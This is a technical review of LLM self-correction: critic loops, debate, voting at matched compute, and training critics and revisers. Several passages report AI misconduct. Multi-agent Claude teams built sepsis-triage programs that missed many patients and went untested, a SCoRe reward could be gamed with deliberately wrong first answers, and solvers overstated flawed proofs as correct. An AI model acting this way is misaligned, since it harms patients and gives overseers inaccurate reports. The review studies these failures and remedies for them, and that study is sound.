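| Blocksworld problems solved, percent | Solver alone | With its own critic | With an exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Valmeekam and colleagues) | 40 | 55 | 88 |
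| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 64.2 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.0 | 89.5 | – |

When Gemini took the majority of five verdicts on each plan, its score rose further to 89.3 percent, close to its score with the exact checker. It also improved from 60.7 to 93.2 percent on delivery-planning problems and, with five verdicts, from 22.3 to 37.8 percent on a version of Mystery Blocksworld.

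The main difference from the earlier experiments is in the critic's instructions. Valmeekam and colleagues had described the rules and asked GPT-4 to verify the plan, without restricting what form its feedback took. Bohnet and colleagues' critic had to do three things for every move:

1. Look up the conditions for that move.
2. Check whether each condition holds.
3. Apply the move and write down the new arrangement of blocks.

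In one example, the ninth move of a plan picks up block 2, although an earlier move put block 3 on top of it. The critic could detect the error because it had tracked the arrangement of the blocks. A critic that only checks whether the plan sounds plausible has no such record to compare the move with.

Bohnet and colleagues removed these instructions in stages on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with up to seven blocks:

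| What the critic's prompt contains | First plan right | Right after the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, three-step check and an order to verify each move | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| Same, without the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Only the order to verify each move | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Only a general request to verify the plan step by step | 56.1% | 57.5% |

With the general request, the gain nearly disappeared. The loop also made little more than half as many model calls, which suggests that this critic accepted plans sooner. Adding eight worked examples of verification to the full prompt raised the final score by only 0.2 points. The researchers had used an exact checker to select those examples, so the loop evidently didn't depend on that use of gold labels. However, the solver did receive 16 solved problems as examples, and the researchers chose that number and other settings using problems with known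 outcomes.

With templates from Stechly and colleagues and problems described in ordinary English, self-critique changed Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 18.5 to 19.2 percent. A version with written-out reasoning raised the score from 20.3 to 29.7 percent, and the same version raised it from 39.2 to 65.0 percent when the problems were in a formal planning language. So neither a newer model nor a better prompt was enough by itself to make self-critique work. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, gained nothing on Blocksworld even with the better prompt.

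These comparisons explain much of the dispute. Running the detailed prompt on the original GPT-4 would show how much of the difference comes from the model, but nobody seems to have done this. The method also works only for a fairly narrow range of tasks. The critic has to work through a plan step by step, as a program would, which requires a complete list of rules that tasks like planning a holiday or assessing a medical argument don't have.

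### Proofs that pass five checks

A proof has stricter rules than a holiday plan, but a critic can't check it mechanically when it is in ordinary mathematical English. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, tried a critic loop on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The same model played both roles:

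1. The solver writes a proof, then reviews and improves it once.
2. The critic checks every step and writes a report of the problems it finds.
3. In an optional step, the model reviews the report and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
4. The solver revises the proof, and the critic checks it again.
5. The loop accepts a proof only if it passes five checks. It gives up if serious problems keep returning.

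The critic's prompt distinguishes an error that breaks the argument from a gap in its justification. The critic skips whatever depends on an error, but when it finds a gap, it assumes the claim is true and continues checking. It is not allowed to repair anything itself, which could help with a failure that Naik and colleagues observed, where critics supplied a missing argument and then gave the proof credit for it.

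The pipeline solved five of the six problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, and failed on the sixth with all three. In a separate evaluation by MathArena, a group that tests models on new competitions, the same models scored 31.6, 21.4 and 38.1 percent when they wrote 32 solutions to each problem and picked the best themselves. The pipeline's early solutions to two problems used hints, to try induction on one and coordinate geometry on the other, but it later solved both without hints, with more computation.

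MathArena also ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students. The pipeline scored 94.5 percent, while the model alone scored 57.7 percent. This is stronger evidence than the olympiad result because someone other than the pipeline's developers ran the test, and the competition took place after the code's release.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from criticism. Gemini could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per call and nearly always used them all on its first attempt. The second call let it continue unfinished work, and Huang and Yang saw the proofs improve noticeably at that point, before the critic had read them. They also ran the pipeline repeatedly on each problem without reporting the number of runs, so the comparison with 32 attempts isn't at matched compute.

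In Huang and Yang's experience, the critic seldom misses a serious error and sometimes complains about trivial gaps, but they didn't measure its accuracy. Running five checks makes misses less likely and false alarms more likely. The pipeline can tolerate false alarms because a rejected proof gets another revision, and the solver may respond to a mistaken complaint by explaining the step more clearly, which rarely makes a proof wrong. But when the mistaken complaint is about a short numerical answer, the solver can do little except change the answer.

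### From competitions to research

Several systems in 2026 applied similar loops to open research problems. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (April 2026), one of them, Aletheia, is based on Google's Gemini Deep Think and repeatedly generates, verifies and corrects its work. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) presents Rethlas, in which one agent writes a proof and another checks it and sends back comments. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares the two agents to a mathematician and a referee.

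In Rethlas, a proof that the critic approves is only a candidate. A second system, Archon, translates it into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and fills any gaps it finds. The critic, which has no gold labels, therefore filters proofs before a much more reliable test. Errors it misses waste time in translation, but they don't end up in the final result as long as the formal statement matches the original problem.

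The best figures on a critic's reliability in research come from *QED* (2026), an open-source system tested on 18 research projects. It separates the solver from the critic because sharing one context had led to circular reasoning. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the critic accepted 17 of the solver's 214 candidate proofs, and experts in the relevant fields then accepted all 17.

With only 17 accepted proofs, the true share of flawed ones could still be as high as about 16 percent. But if most of the 197 rejected proofs were wrong, a critic that missed even 5 percent of wrong proofs would probably have accepted about ten of them. This one accepted none, so it must have been far stricter than the critics in most of the experiments described earlier. The published figures don't show how many sound proofs it rejected. Rejecting sound proofs may be acceptable in research, where a system that solves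 only a few problems is still useful, but a system that has to answer every question can't be this strict.

### How much room there is to improve

The solver's initial accuracy affects the result as much as the ease of checking does. By the break-even rule, a solver that starts with few right answers has few that revision could make wrong, so its accuracy can rise even if its revisions are poor.

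In an extreme case, the shares that Stav and colleagues published imply that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 77 percent of its right answers on Humanity's Last Exam to wrong ones and corrected only 12 percent of its wrong answers. Its accuracy still rose, from 11.0 to 13.5 percent. A model that picked a new answer at random on questions with five options would lose 80 percent of its right answers and correct 20 percent of its wrong ones, so the gain isn't evidence that Claude could detect its mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which started at 34.2 percent, lost about 27 percent of its right answers and corrected 16 percent of its wrong ones. Its changes were more selective, but its accuracy rose less.

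*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) has a similar problem. It introduced CorrectBench, which compares correction methods on seven sets of roughly 100 questions each. The largest average gains were on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, where Self-Refine raised accuracy from 18.6 to 40.7 percent. But these questions have four options, so guessing should give 25 percent. A first score below that suggests a fault in the first prompt or in how the researchers extracted the answers, and revision may partly have repaired that fault instead of the reasoning.

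Its other results vary by method. Averaged over the models, Self-Refine gained 5.3 points on GSM8K, Reflexion without outside tools lost 18.8, and chain-of-thought prompting, which involves no revision, gained 5.5. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Self-Refine gained 6.7 points, while chain-of-thought prompting lost 2.5.

A solver can also be too weak to benefit. On Wordle, Mistral Large scored close to zero both before and after revision. Gains seem most likely when the solver often fails but has the knowledge to succeed, as in SAT and planning. The MAPS Critic's gain on OlympiadBench also fits, since the pipeline solved only 24 percent of the problems without it.

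### Models that already check their work

Many current models review their reasoning before giving a first answer, which could leave less for a critic to find. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* concludes that such models gain little from further correction. That conclusion rests largely on DeepSeek-V3, whose scores stayed close to the baseline on most tasks. It is a doubtful example because it is a general model that learned some checking habits from the outputs of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. QwQ, a smaller model that does write out long reasoning, improved considerably on most of the same benchmarks.

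It is also unclear how well models check themselves while reasoning. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the reasoning of open models and found that the models often corrected them within the same response, even without special training for long reasoning. This result is more favourable than the blind spot Tsui measured, also with planted errors, so self-correction probably depends on the kind of error and where it appears.

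Planted errors may be easier to notice than a model's own. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that spontaneous changes of approach, such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate", appeared in only 6.3 percent of more than a million solutions by small models. Solutions with these changes were usually less accurate than the others. This doesn't prove that changing approach lowers accuracy, because models may do it more often on hard problems.

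In a second experiment, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro prompted the model to reconsider and try again. When the model had been uncertain in its first attempt, this raised accuracy by 8.4 points on a set of 500 maths problems. A model can benefit from an outside prompt to reconsider even if its spontaneous changes rarely help. However, the models in the study had at most 8 billion parameters, and the one they studied most had 1.5 billion.

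There is less evidence on stronger models, and it is mixed. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the newest large model in Stav and colleagues' test, gained about one point on each part of BBEH. Liu and Meng found gains for Claude Opus 4.6 and a loss for GPT-5. The 29-model study from September 2026 covered only open-weight models. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of these. They make fewer errors before any critique, which leaves less room for improvement, but the *QED* results suggest that newer models can also be much better critics on hard material.

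### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, from January 2026, offers another reason why strong models might gain little. Its "error depth hypothesis", mentioned earlier, is that fewer of these models' errors are slips that rereading can fix.

The paper tested three older models on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems:

| | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
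|---|---|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Errors that were calculation slips | 22% | 62% | 37% |
| Correction rate, one revision | 16.7% | 26.8% | 29.1% |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 6–35% | 20–34% | 22–37% |

DeepSeek, the strongest model, had the lowest correction rate, as the hypothesis predicts. But it made only 30 errors and fixed five, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The two weaker models don't fit the hypothesis well. Claude made far fewer calculation slips than GPT-3.5, so the hypothesis predicts that it would correct a smaller share of its errors, but it corrected a slightly larger share.

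The gap between DeepSeek and the other two was much larger over three rounds and is unlikely to be due to chance. However, each three-round figure comes from the best round, which a developer couldn't identify without gold labels. The models also classified their own errors as slips, faulty logic or misunderstandings, and a model that misunderstood a problem can't reliably judge whether it did.

Giving the models a hint based on their own guess about where their error was hurt GPT-3.5 and Claude, possibly because they often pointed to the wrong step. The paper reports that the hint hurt all three models, but in its table DeepSeek went from five corrections to eight.

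The results of Stav and colleagues allow a broader test. The following correction rates are calculated from their published shares, with the models in order of their initial accuracy on SAT:

| Correction rate, percent | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 50 | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58 | 24 | 27 | 19 |
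| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74 | 14 | 20 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68 | 22 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemini Pro | 100 | 9 | 25 | 16 |

Stronger models don't always make errors that are harder to correct. Gemini Pro, the strongest model, has the lowest correction rate only on BBEH's open answers. On SAT, better solvers tend to correct a larger share of their errors. Whether an SAT error comes from a failed search or a careless guess, the model can find the broken condition in the same way. Being good at such problems probably helps with both solving and checking.

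So the hypothesis may hold for word problems and other tasks where checking an answer means understanding the question again. A fair test would have people classify the errors and would compare models on problems they all got wrong, because problems that only weak models fail are likely to be easier to correct.

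## Critique compared with spending the same compute on sampling

A critic loop gives the solver several attempts at a problem, so it can beat a single attempt even when the critic's comments are useless. In the earlier example, the critic's approval raised the share of right answers from 60 to 82 percent. A solver that ignored every comment and wrote a fresh solution after each rejection would see the same gain, all of it from having more attempts and a rough way of choosing among them.

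Voting among independently sampled answers has both advantages and needs no critic, so a gain can be credited to critique only if the critique loop is more accurate than a vote that uses the same compute.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested how much the content of feedback matters. Agents answered a question, then revised their answers twice after reading other agents' answers, their own previous answer or, as a placebo, answers to unrelated questions. On hard arithmetic word problems, where the model started at about 10 percent accuracy, rereading its own answer raised accuracy by 18.2 points and reading other agents' answers raised it by 16.4. They conclude that the gain comes from reconsidering the question, not from what the other agents wrote. The placebo left agents with about the same variety of answers as rereading did, but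 this is less direct evidence because variety doesn't measure accuracy.

### A token budget for one problem

Suppose a solution takes 1,000 tokens and a critique takes 500. The solver answers once, then the loop runs for three rounds, each with a critique and a new solution. The seven calls produce four solutions and three critiques, a total of 5,500 output tokens.

The models also have to read. In each round the critic reads the problem and the latest solution (1,200 tokens), and the solver reads both of these and the critique (1,700 tokens). With the 200 tokens for the first attempt, that adds 8,900. An independent sample reads 200 tokens and writes 1,000. The number of samples that cost the same as the loop depends on what we count:

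| What we count | Critic loop | One sample | Samples for the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Tokens written | 5,500 | 1,000 | 5.5 |
| Tokens written and read | 14,400 | 1,200 | 12 |
| The same, if every prompt includes all earlier drafts and critiques | 23,400 | 1,200 | 19.5 |
| Price, if reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one | 7,280 | 1,040 | 7 |

A fair baseline for this critique loop is a vote among five to 19 answers. Chen's Verbal Process Supervision, which can run for four rounds, was compared with a vote among only five. However, the loop uses just 2,900 tokens when it accepts the first answer, so researchers should count average token use over all problems, not the maximum.

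The critic can use more of the budget than any other part of the pipeline. In *Batch-of-Thought* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the critic accounted for between 37 and 64 percent of the budget of an ordinary critic loop with GPT-4o, depending on the benchmark.

Hidden reasoning can use more compute than the visible text. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) counts hidden reasoning, tool requests and messages between agents against a fixed limit for the whole system. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) also counts failed attempts and the calls that assign work.

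Compute budgets can be hard to match. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares systems by the number of thinking tokens requested, because the provider's count of tokens used was unreliable. With 100 tokens requested, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.2 percent as a sequence of agents and 33.3 percent as a single agent, but the sequence wrote nearly four times as many visible words. With 1,000 tokens requested, the single agent scored 55.1 percent and the sequence 50.7 percent.

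In a pipeline with several stages, backtracking takes more calls the earlier it restarts. A system like MAPS makes five calls on its first pass, including the critic's. If the critic sends the caption back three times, and each return reruns all four stages and the critic, the total is 20 calls. Three returns to the last stage would bring the total to 11. Twenty calls would also be enough to run the four stages five times without a critic and then vote on the answers.

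A critique loop can also take longer to finish than independent sampling. If a model writes 50 tokens per second, the example loop takes 110 seconds, because each call has to wait for the one before. Twelve independent samples can run at the same time and finish in 20 seconds. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found the same limit in teams of agents, where adding agents generally saved more time on tasks that split into independent parts than on tasks in which each part depended on the last.

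### Refining eight solutions before a vote

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, combine critique with voting. Their method, published in August 2026, uses one model in every role and no gold labels:

1. The model writes eight independent solutions.
2. It continues or rewrites each solution, criticises the result and then corrects it.
3. It repeats step 2 until every solution has been through four rounds.
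4. The system returns the most common of the eight final answers.

Bilal and colleagues tested four small open models on five sets of maths problems. They also ran two of the models without the critique, so these went straight from rewriting to correcting. The averages for that version are calculated from the published scores.

| Average accuracy, percent | Vote among eight | Refined, no critique | Refined, with critique |
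|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0 | 42.7 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2 | 21.9 | 25.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0 | – | 29.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 20.5 | – | 24.9 |

The full method beat the vote by 4.5 to 12.5 points on average. For the two models tested with and without the critique, about two thirds of the gain remained without it. The critique added 1.9 and 3.8 points but required 32 more calls per problem, so this difference might partly come from the extra computation.

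The largest single gain was on MATH, where Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4 percent with voting, 55.6 percent with rewriting but no critique, and 58.0 percent with rewriting and critique. Such a large gain from rewriting alone suggests that many of the first solutions were unfinished or badly formatted, though the paper doesn't test this.

Both sides of the comparison start from eight samples, but they don't use the same amount of compute. Refinement makes 8 + 8 × 4 × 3 = 104 calls, while the vote makes 8. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge this, and report how much accuracy the method gains for each extra unit of compute, measured in TFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations):

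| | Gain over voting, points | Extra TFLOPs | Points per 1,000 extra TFLOPs | Samples for the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5.6 | 2,624 | 2.1 | about 50 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.5 | 728 | 17.1 | about 270 |
| Ministral-8B | 7.4 | 2,184 | 3.4 | about 170 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 4.5 | 3,257 | 1.4 | about 190 |

The last column is an estimate based on the published differences in compute, assuming eight samples take eight times as much compute as one. The points-per-TFLOP figures measure the gain from the extra compute, but not what the same compute would have gained if used for more samples.

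Voting might not have matched refinement even with the same compute. A vote among eight solutions raised these models' averages by less than 3 points over a single solution. Bilal and colleagues also found that new samples increasingly repeated old lines of reasoning, with only about 2.5 distinct ones among 32 solutions to a problem from the 2024 AIME competition. The paper doesn't include a vote among 50 to 270 solutions, which would have shown whether refinement was the better use of the compute.

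The paper's worked example is also limited evidence for critique. In a geometry problem, the critic rejects part of an argument that has already reached the right answer, 28 degrees, and proposes an equation that would make the angle negative. The model then rebuilds the argument. In another of the eight solutions, the model changes a right answer to a wrong one in the last round. The vote still gives the right answer because five of the eight solutions agree on it.

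### Whether to solve again or verify

A simpler use of a critic is to have it grade several finished solutions and pick the best, with no revision. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared this with voting at equal compute. They measured cost as

C = S(1 + λV)

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of times the critic checks each one, and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. Eight solutions with 32 checks each, every check twice as long as a solution, cost 8 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 520. The same budget would pay for a vote among 520 solutions. The formula counts only written tokens, so it slightly understates the cost of checking.

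Singhi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to check solutions to MATH problems. With 32 checks per solution, it matched voting with a quarter as many solutions, but when they included the compute used for the checks, it needed 8 times as much compute to match voting and 128 times as much to improve on voting's best result by 3.8 percent. The reasoning model QwQ-32B needed 4 times as much to match voting and 16 times as much for a 2.5 percent gain on harder problems.

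A good critic can exceed the accuracy that voting reaches with more samples. Suppose a solver gives the right answer to a problem 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time. Taking more samples makes voting more likely to choose the wrong answer, but a critic that can tell the two apart could pick the right one. In the tests on MATH, voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions. On the harder AIME problems, the critic nearly doubled voting's success rate, though it used 256 times as much compute.

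Singhi and colleagues also estimated how a system with a critic should divide its compute budget, C, between generating solutions and checking them. The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39, so a system with ten times the budget should generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often.

*Batch-of-Thought* makes checking cheaper by having the critic review answers to up to eight different questions together. The critic reads its instructions only once and can compare the answers. In cost tests with GPT-4o, batches of eight lowered the total cost by 38 to 61 percent. Yang and colleagues report that a vote among three answers was less accurate and cost 1.3 to 6.7 times as much. This is a counterexample to the pattern in which voting wins at equal cost, but it depends on having related questions to review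 together. In a separate test on maths questions, reviewing them in batches gave slightly lower accuracy than reviewing them one at a time (85.3 versus 86.5 percent).

### Debate and voting

In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own, so each agent acts as both solver and critic. Huang and colleagues, who had found that models usually got worse when they reviewed their own answers, also compared debate with voting. They used three copies of GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K:

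| Answers generated | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

A single answer scored 76.7 percent, so debate looks useful until the vote gets the same number of answers. And counting answers still favours debate, because it leaves out the cost of reading. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the number of independent samples that use as many tokens as a debate:

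k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here K agents answer in each of T rounds, and r is the share of a sample's tokens that the model generates rather than reads. The second term is the compute used to read the other agents' latest answers. With three agents, three rounds and r = 0.8, k is 18.6, about twice the nine answers that Huang and colleagues used in the vote.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) used seven benchmarks to compare debate among five agents with a vote on the same agents' first answers. The vote needed no discussion, so it always used less compute than the debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 72.1 percent for a single agent, 73.8 for the best form of debate and 76.9 for the vote. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4.

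Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which an agent treats each answer it reads as one more vote. Suppose an agent's belief amounts to 6 votes for the right answer and 4 against, and it reads five answers from agents that are also right 60 percent of the time. On average it adds 3 votes for and 2 against, which makes 9 to 6, still 60 percent. Discussion can move an individual agent either way, but the expected belief stays the same. (A process with this property is called a martingale.)

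The argument assumes that good explanations are no more persuasive than bad ones. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a theory in which agents infer something about the problem from each other's answers and debate can beat the first vote under certain conditions. The accuracy figures for these small models fit Choi and colleagues' account better. When they used an oracle to stop agents from abandoning right answers, Qwen's average rose above 82 percent, so protecting right answers matters as much in debates as in critic loops.

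Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-read the results of nine studies to see how often this pattern appears. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system beat a single answer and the study also included a result from repeated sampling. In 53 of these, the multi-agent system did not beat repeated sampling. Across all 474 comparisons with sampling or a matched budget, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average. But six of the nine studies were sceptical re-examinations, so these figures don't show how often such systems help in general.

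In one experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated broad exam questions for three rounds. The debate scored 56.7 percent and used 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote scored 58.1 percent and used 13,982. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the debate also made errors harder to notice, because the agents ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4 percent of questions, compared with 2.4 percent for five independent answers.

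Discussion helps more when the agents have different information. In another of his tests, each of five agents received only part of the evidence. Debate chose the right option 18.2 percent of the time, compared with 1.0 percent for a vote among 30 samples with the same partial views and nearly the same compute. Both did worse than guessing among the four options, which would have given 25 percent, while one agent with all the evidence scored 92.5 percent. It is therefore better to give one agent all the evidence when it fits in one prompt.

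### Larger teams

Adding agents brings less new information if they tend to give the same answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna measure this with a formula from survey statistics:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of agents, ρ is how strongly their answers agree, and N_eff is the equivalent number of independent agents. If ρ is 0.8, thirty agents are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more agents can't raise N_eff above 1.25. On the arithmetic word problems, thirty debating agents were equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, compared with about 6 when each agent reread only its own answer.

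Voting helps little when a model keeps giving the same answer. On hard multiple-choice questions, separate samples from one model agreed so often that even a very large number would have given little more information than one. Mixing models from three companies helped somewhat, raising the limit for debating agents on those questions from the equivalent of about 1.2 independent answers to 1.9.

Other studies also report little or no gain from adding agents. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), one agent scored 77.08 with an average of 53,549 tokens per task, and a team of seven scored 78.22 with 344,323. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a single agent with a team of three roles. The two tied at 73.9 percent, even when the team had two to three times as much compute.

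A team can also check its work less carefully than one agent would. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), Claude models built programs that decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Each program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, programs written by a manager and eight coders caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two.

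The teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients, and fix the problem when they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues then added reviewers who had to approve each coder's part. They tried dedicated reviewers, coders reviewing each other and review by the manager, and told some reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, who could change any part of it.

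This experiment used only Claude models and measured how agents traded safety against cost, not whether they found correct answers. But it suggests that when each critic in a pipeline approves one stage, every stage can pass review without anyone testing the result.

### Where answers can't be counted

Voting only works when answers can match. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may have almost no sentences in common, and comparing their conclusions doesn't help, because the problem states the conclusion and every attempt ends with it whether or not the argument works. Essays, research plans and long reports are also hard to vote on. When Choi and colleagues tested debate on news summaries, they had no vote to compare it with, so they tracked how much the best agent's summaries in each round overlapped in wording with the reference summaries. The overlap barely changed between rounds.

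Some long answers contain a part that agents can vote on, such as the number at the end of a derivation, although the vote doesn't check the derivation itself. Programs that look different can be run on the same inputs and grouped by their outputs.

For other long answers, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing a multi-agent system with several independent drafts followed by one call that reads them all and chooses or combines them. With the token counts from the earlier budget, six drafts and one such call use 13,900 tokens, slightly fewer than the three-round loop. The final call is itself a critic, so this comparison tests whether its judgement is more useful for revising one draft or for selecting among six. Huang and Yang's olympiad experiment, described earlier, came close to this test but did not match compute.

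## Training critics and revisers, with and without labels

Most of the critics described so far are general-purpose models working from a prompt. A prompt can instruct a critic to report only real errors, but training can also penalize it for each one it invents. In the materials-science test described earlier, invented problems caused about 70 percent of the failed revisions, so such a penalty could prevent many failures.

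The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. In most of these methods, the scores come from gold labels.

### Rewarding a better second answer

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini models to revise their own answers. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on competition maths problems fell from 52.6 percent to 41.4 percent after it reviewed its work.

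The first method trained the model to imitate examples of its own successful corrections. This didn't help, because the examples never showed a right answer that should be left unchanged. A second method paired wrong answers with right ones, and revision then gained 1.8 points. The gain disappeared when pairs with two right answers were added, because the model no longer corrected any wrong answers. Imitation also taught the model to fix its earlier mistakes, even though training was changing which mistakes it made.

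Reinforcement learning lets the model practise on its current mistakes, but a simple version failed too. A model can earn full reward by improving its first answer and then repeating it. Their method, SCoRe, therefore has two stages:

1. The program rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model. The model can then gain only by revising better.
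2. The program rewards both answers and adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is ideally above 1.

With α = 2, the second stage pays:

| First answer → second answer | Reward for the two answers | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

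With the bonus, changing a right answer to a wrong one earns the lowest reward. But a wrong answer followed by a right one now earns more than two right ones. A model could exploit this by giving wrong first answers, but there is little sign that Gemini did, since its first answers on the maths problems improved.

| Gemini 1.5 Flash, maths | Before SCoRe | After SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 52.6% | 60.0% |
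| Second answer right | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Correction rate (calculated) | 10% | 14.5% |
| Corruption rate (calculated) | 30% | 2% |

Before training, revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points; after training, it raised accuracy by 4.4. Of that 15.6-point change, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. On programming problems, where Kumar and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Pro, fixing wrong answers contributed more, and the gain from revision rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points.

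SCoRe also outperformed voting when both were given 32 solutions per problem. Voting among 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 solutions and revising each once raised it by 10.5. This comparison counts solutions but not the compute used to read the first attempt before revising it.

SCoRe needs gold answers or program tests for every training problem, but the trained model needs neither when in use. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of revision.

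Responding to a critic is harder for a solver than rechecking its answer after a neutral request, because the critic may argue for a wrong answer. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) put 327 questions to two small models and had 17 challengers dispute the answers. Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer 84.1 percent of the time when it was wrong and the challenger was right, but only 53.3 percent of the time when it was right and the challenger was wrong. Training for accuracy raised first-answer scores but hardly changed how often the models gave in, and the same was true of SCoRe.

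Their own method has the model answer, argue against its answer in a separate context, rule on the objection and answer again. The reward covers both the ruling and the answers, and it penalizes abandoning a right answer as much as refusing a valid correction. Against 11 leading models, the trained versions of Qwen and Gemma abandoned right answers 25.3 and 36.1 points less often than versions with ordinary training. This method also needs gold answers during training.

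### A verifier for proofs

Proofs have no gold answer to match, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started from human grades in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if sound with minor gaps and 0 if fatally flawed. The researchers then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score, s′, with a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the human score.

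A verifier can earn this reward by correctly scoring a bad proof 0, even if the faults it describes don't exist. A solver that follows its comments will then fix the wrong thing. So the mathematicians also graded the verifier's critiques, and the researchers used those grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults are real and justify the score. Including the meta-verifier's judgement in the reward raised the average quality of the critiques, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the verifier's predicted scores less accurate.

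The solver had a similar honesty problem. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded both parts:

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (quality of the self-critique)

The verifier supplies the proof score. If the self-critique gets full marks for quality, the rewards are:

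| Proof deserves | Solver claims | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a flaw always pays more than hiding it, and fixing the flaw pays more still.

Human grading became slower as the proofs got harder, and in the last two rounds of training an automatic procedure replaced it. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the faults it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no critique found a genuine fault, the proof got a 1. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure. A proof whose flaws the verifier missed every time would enter the training data labelled as correct.

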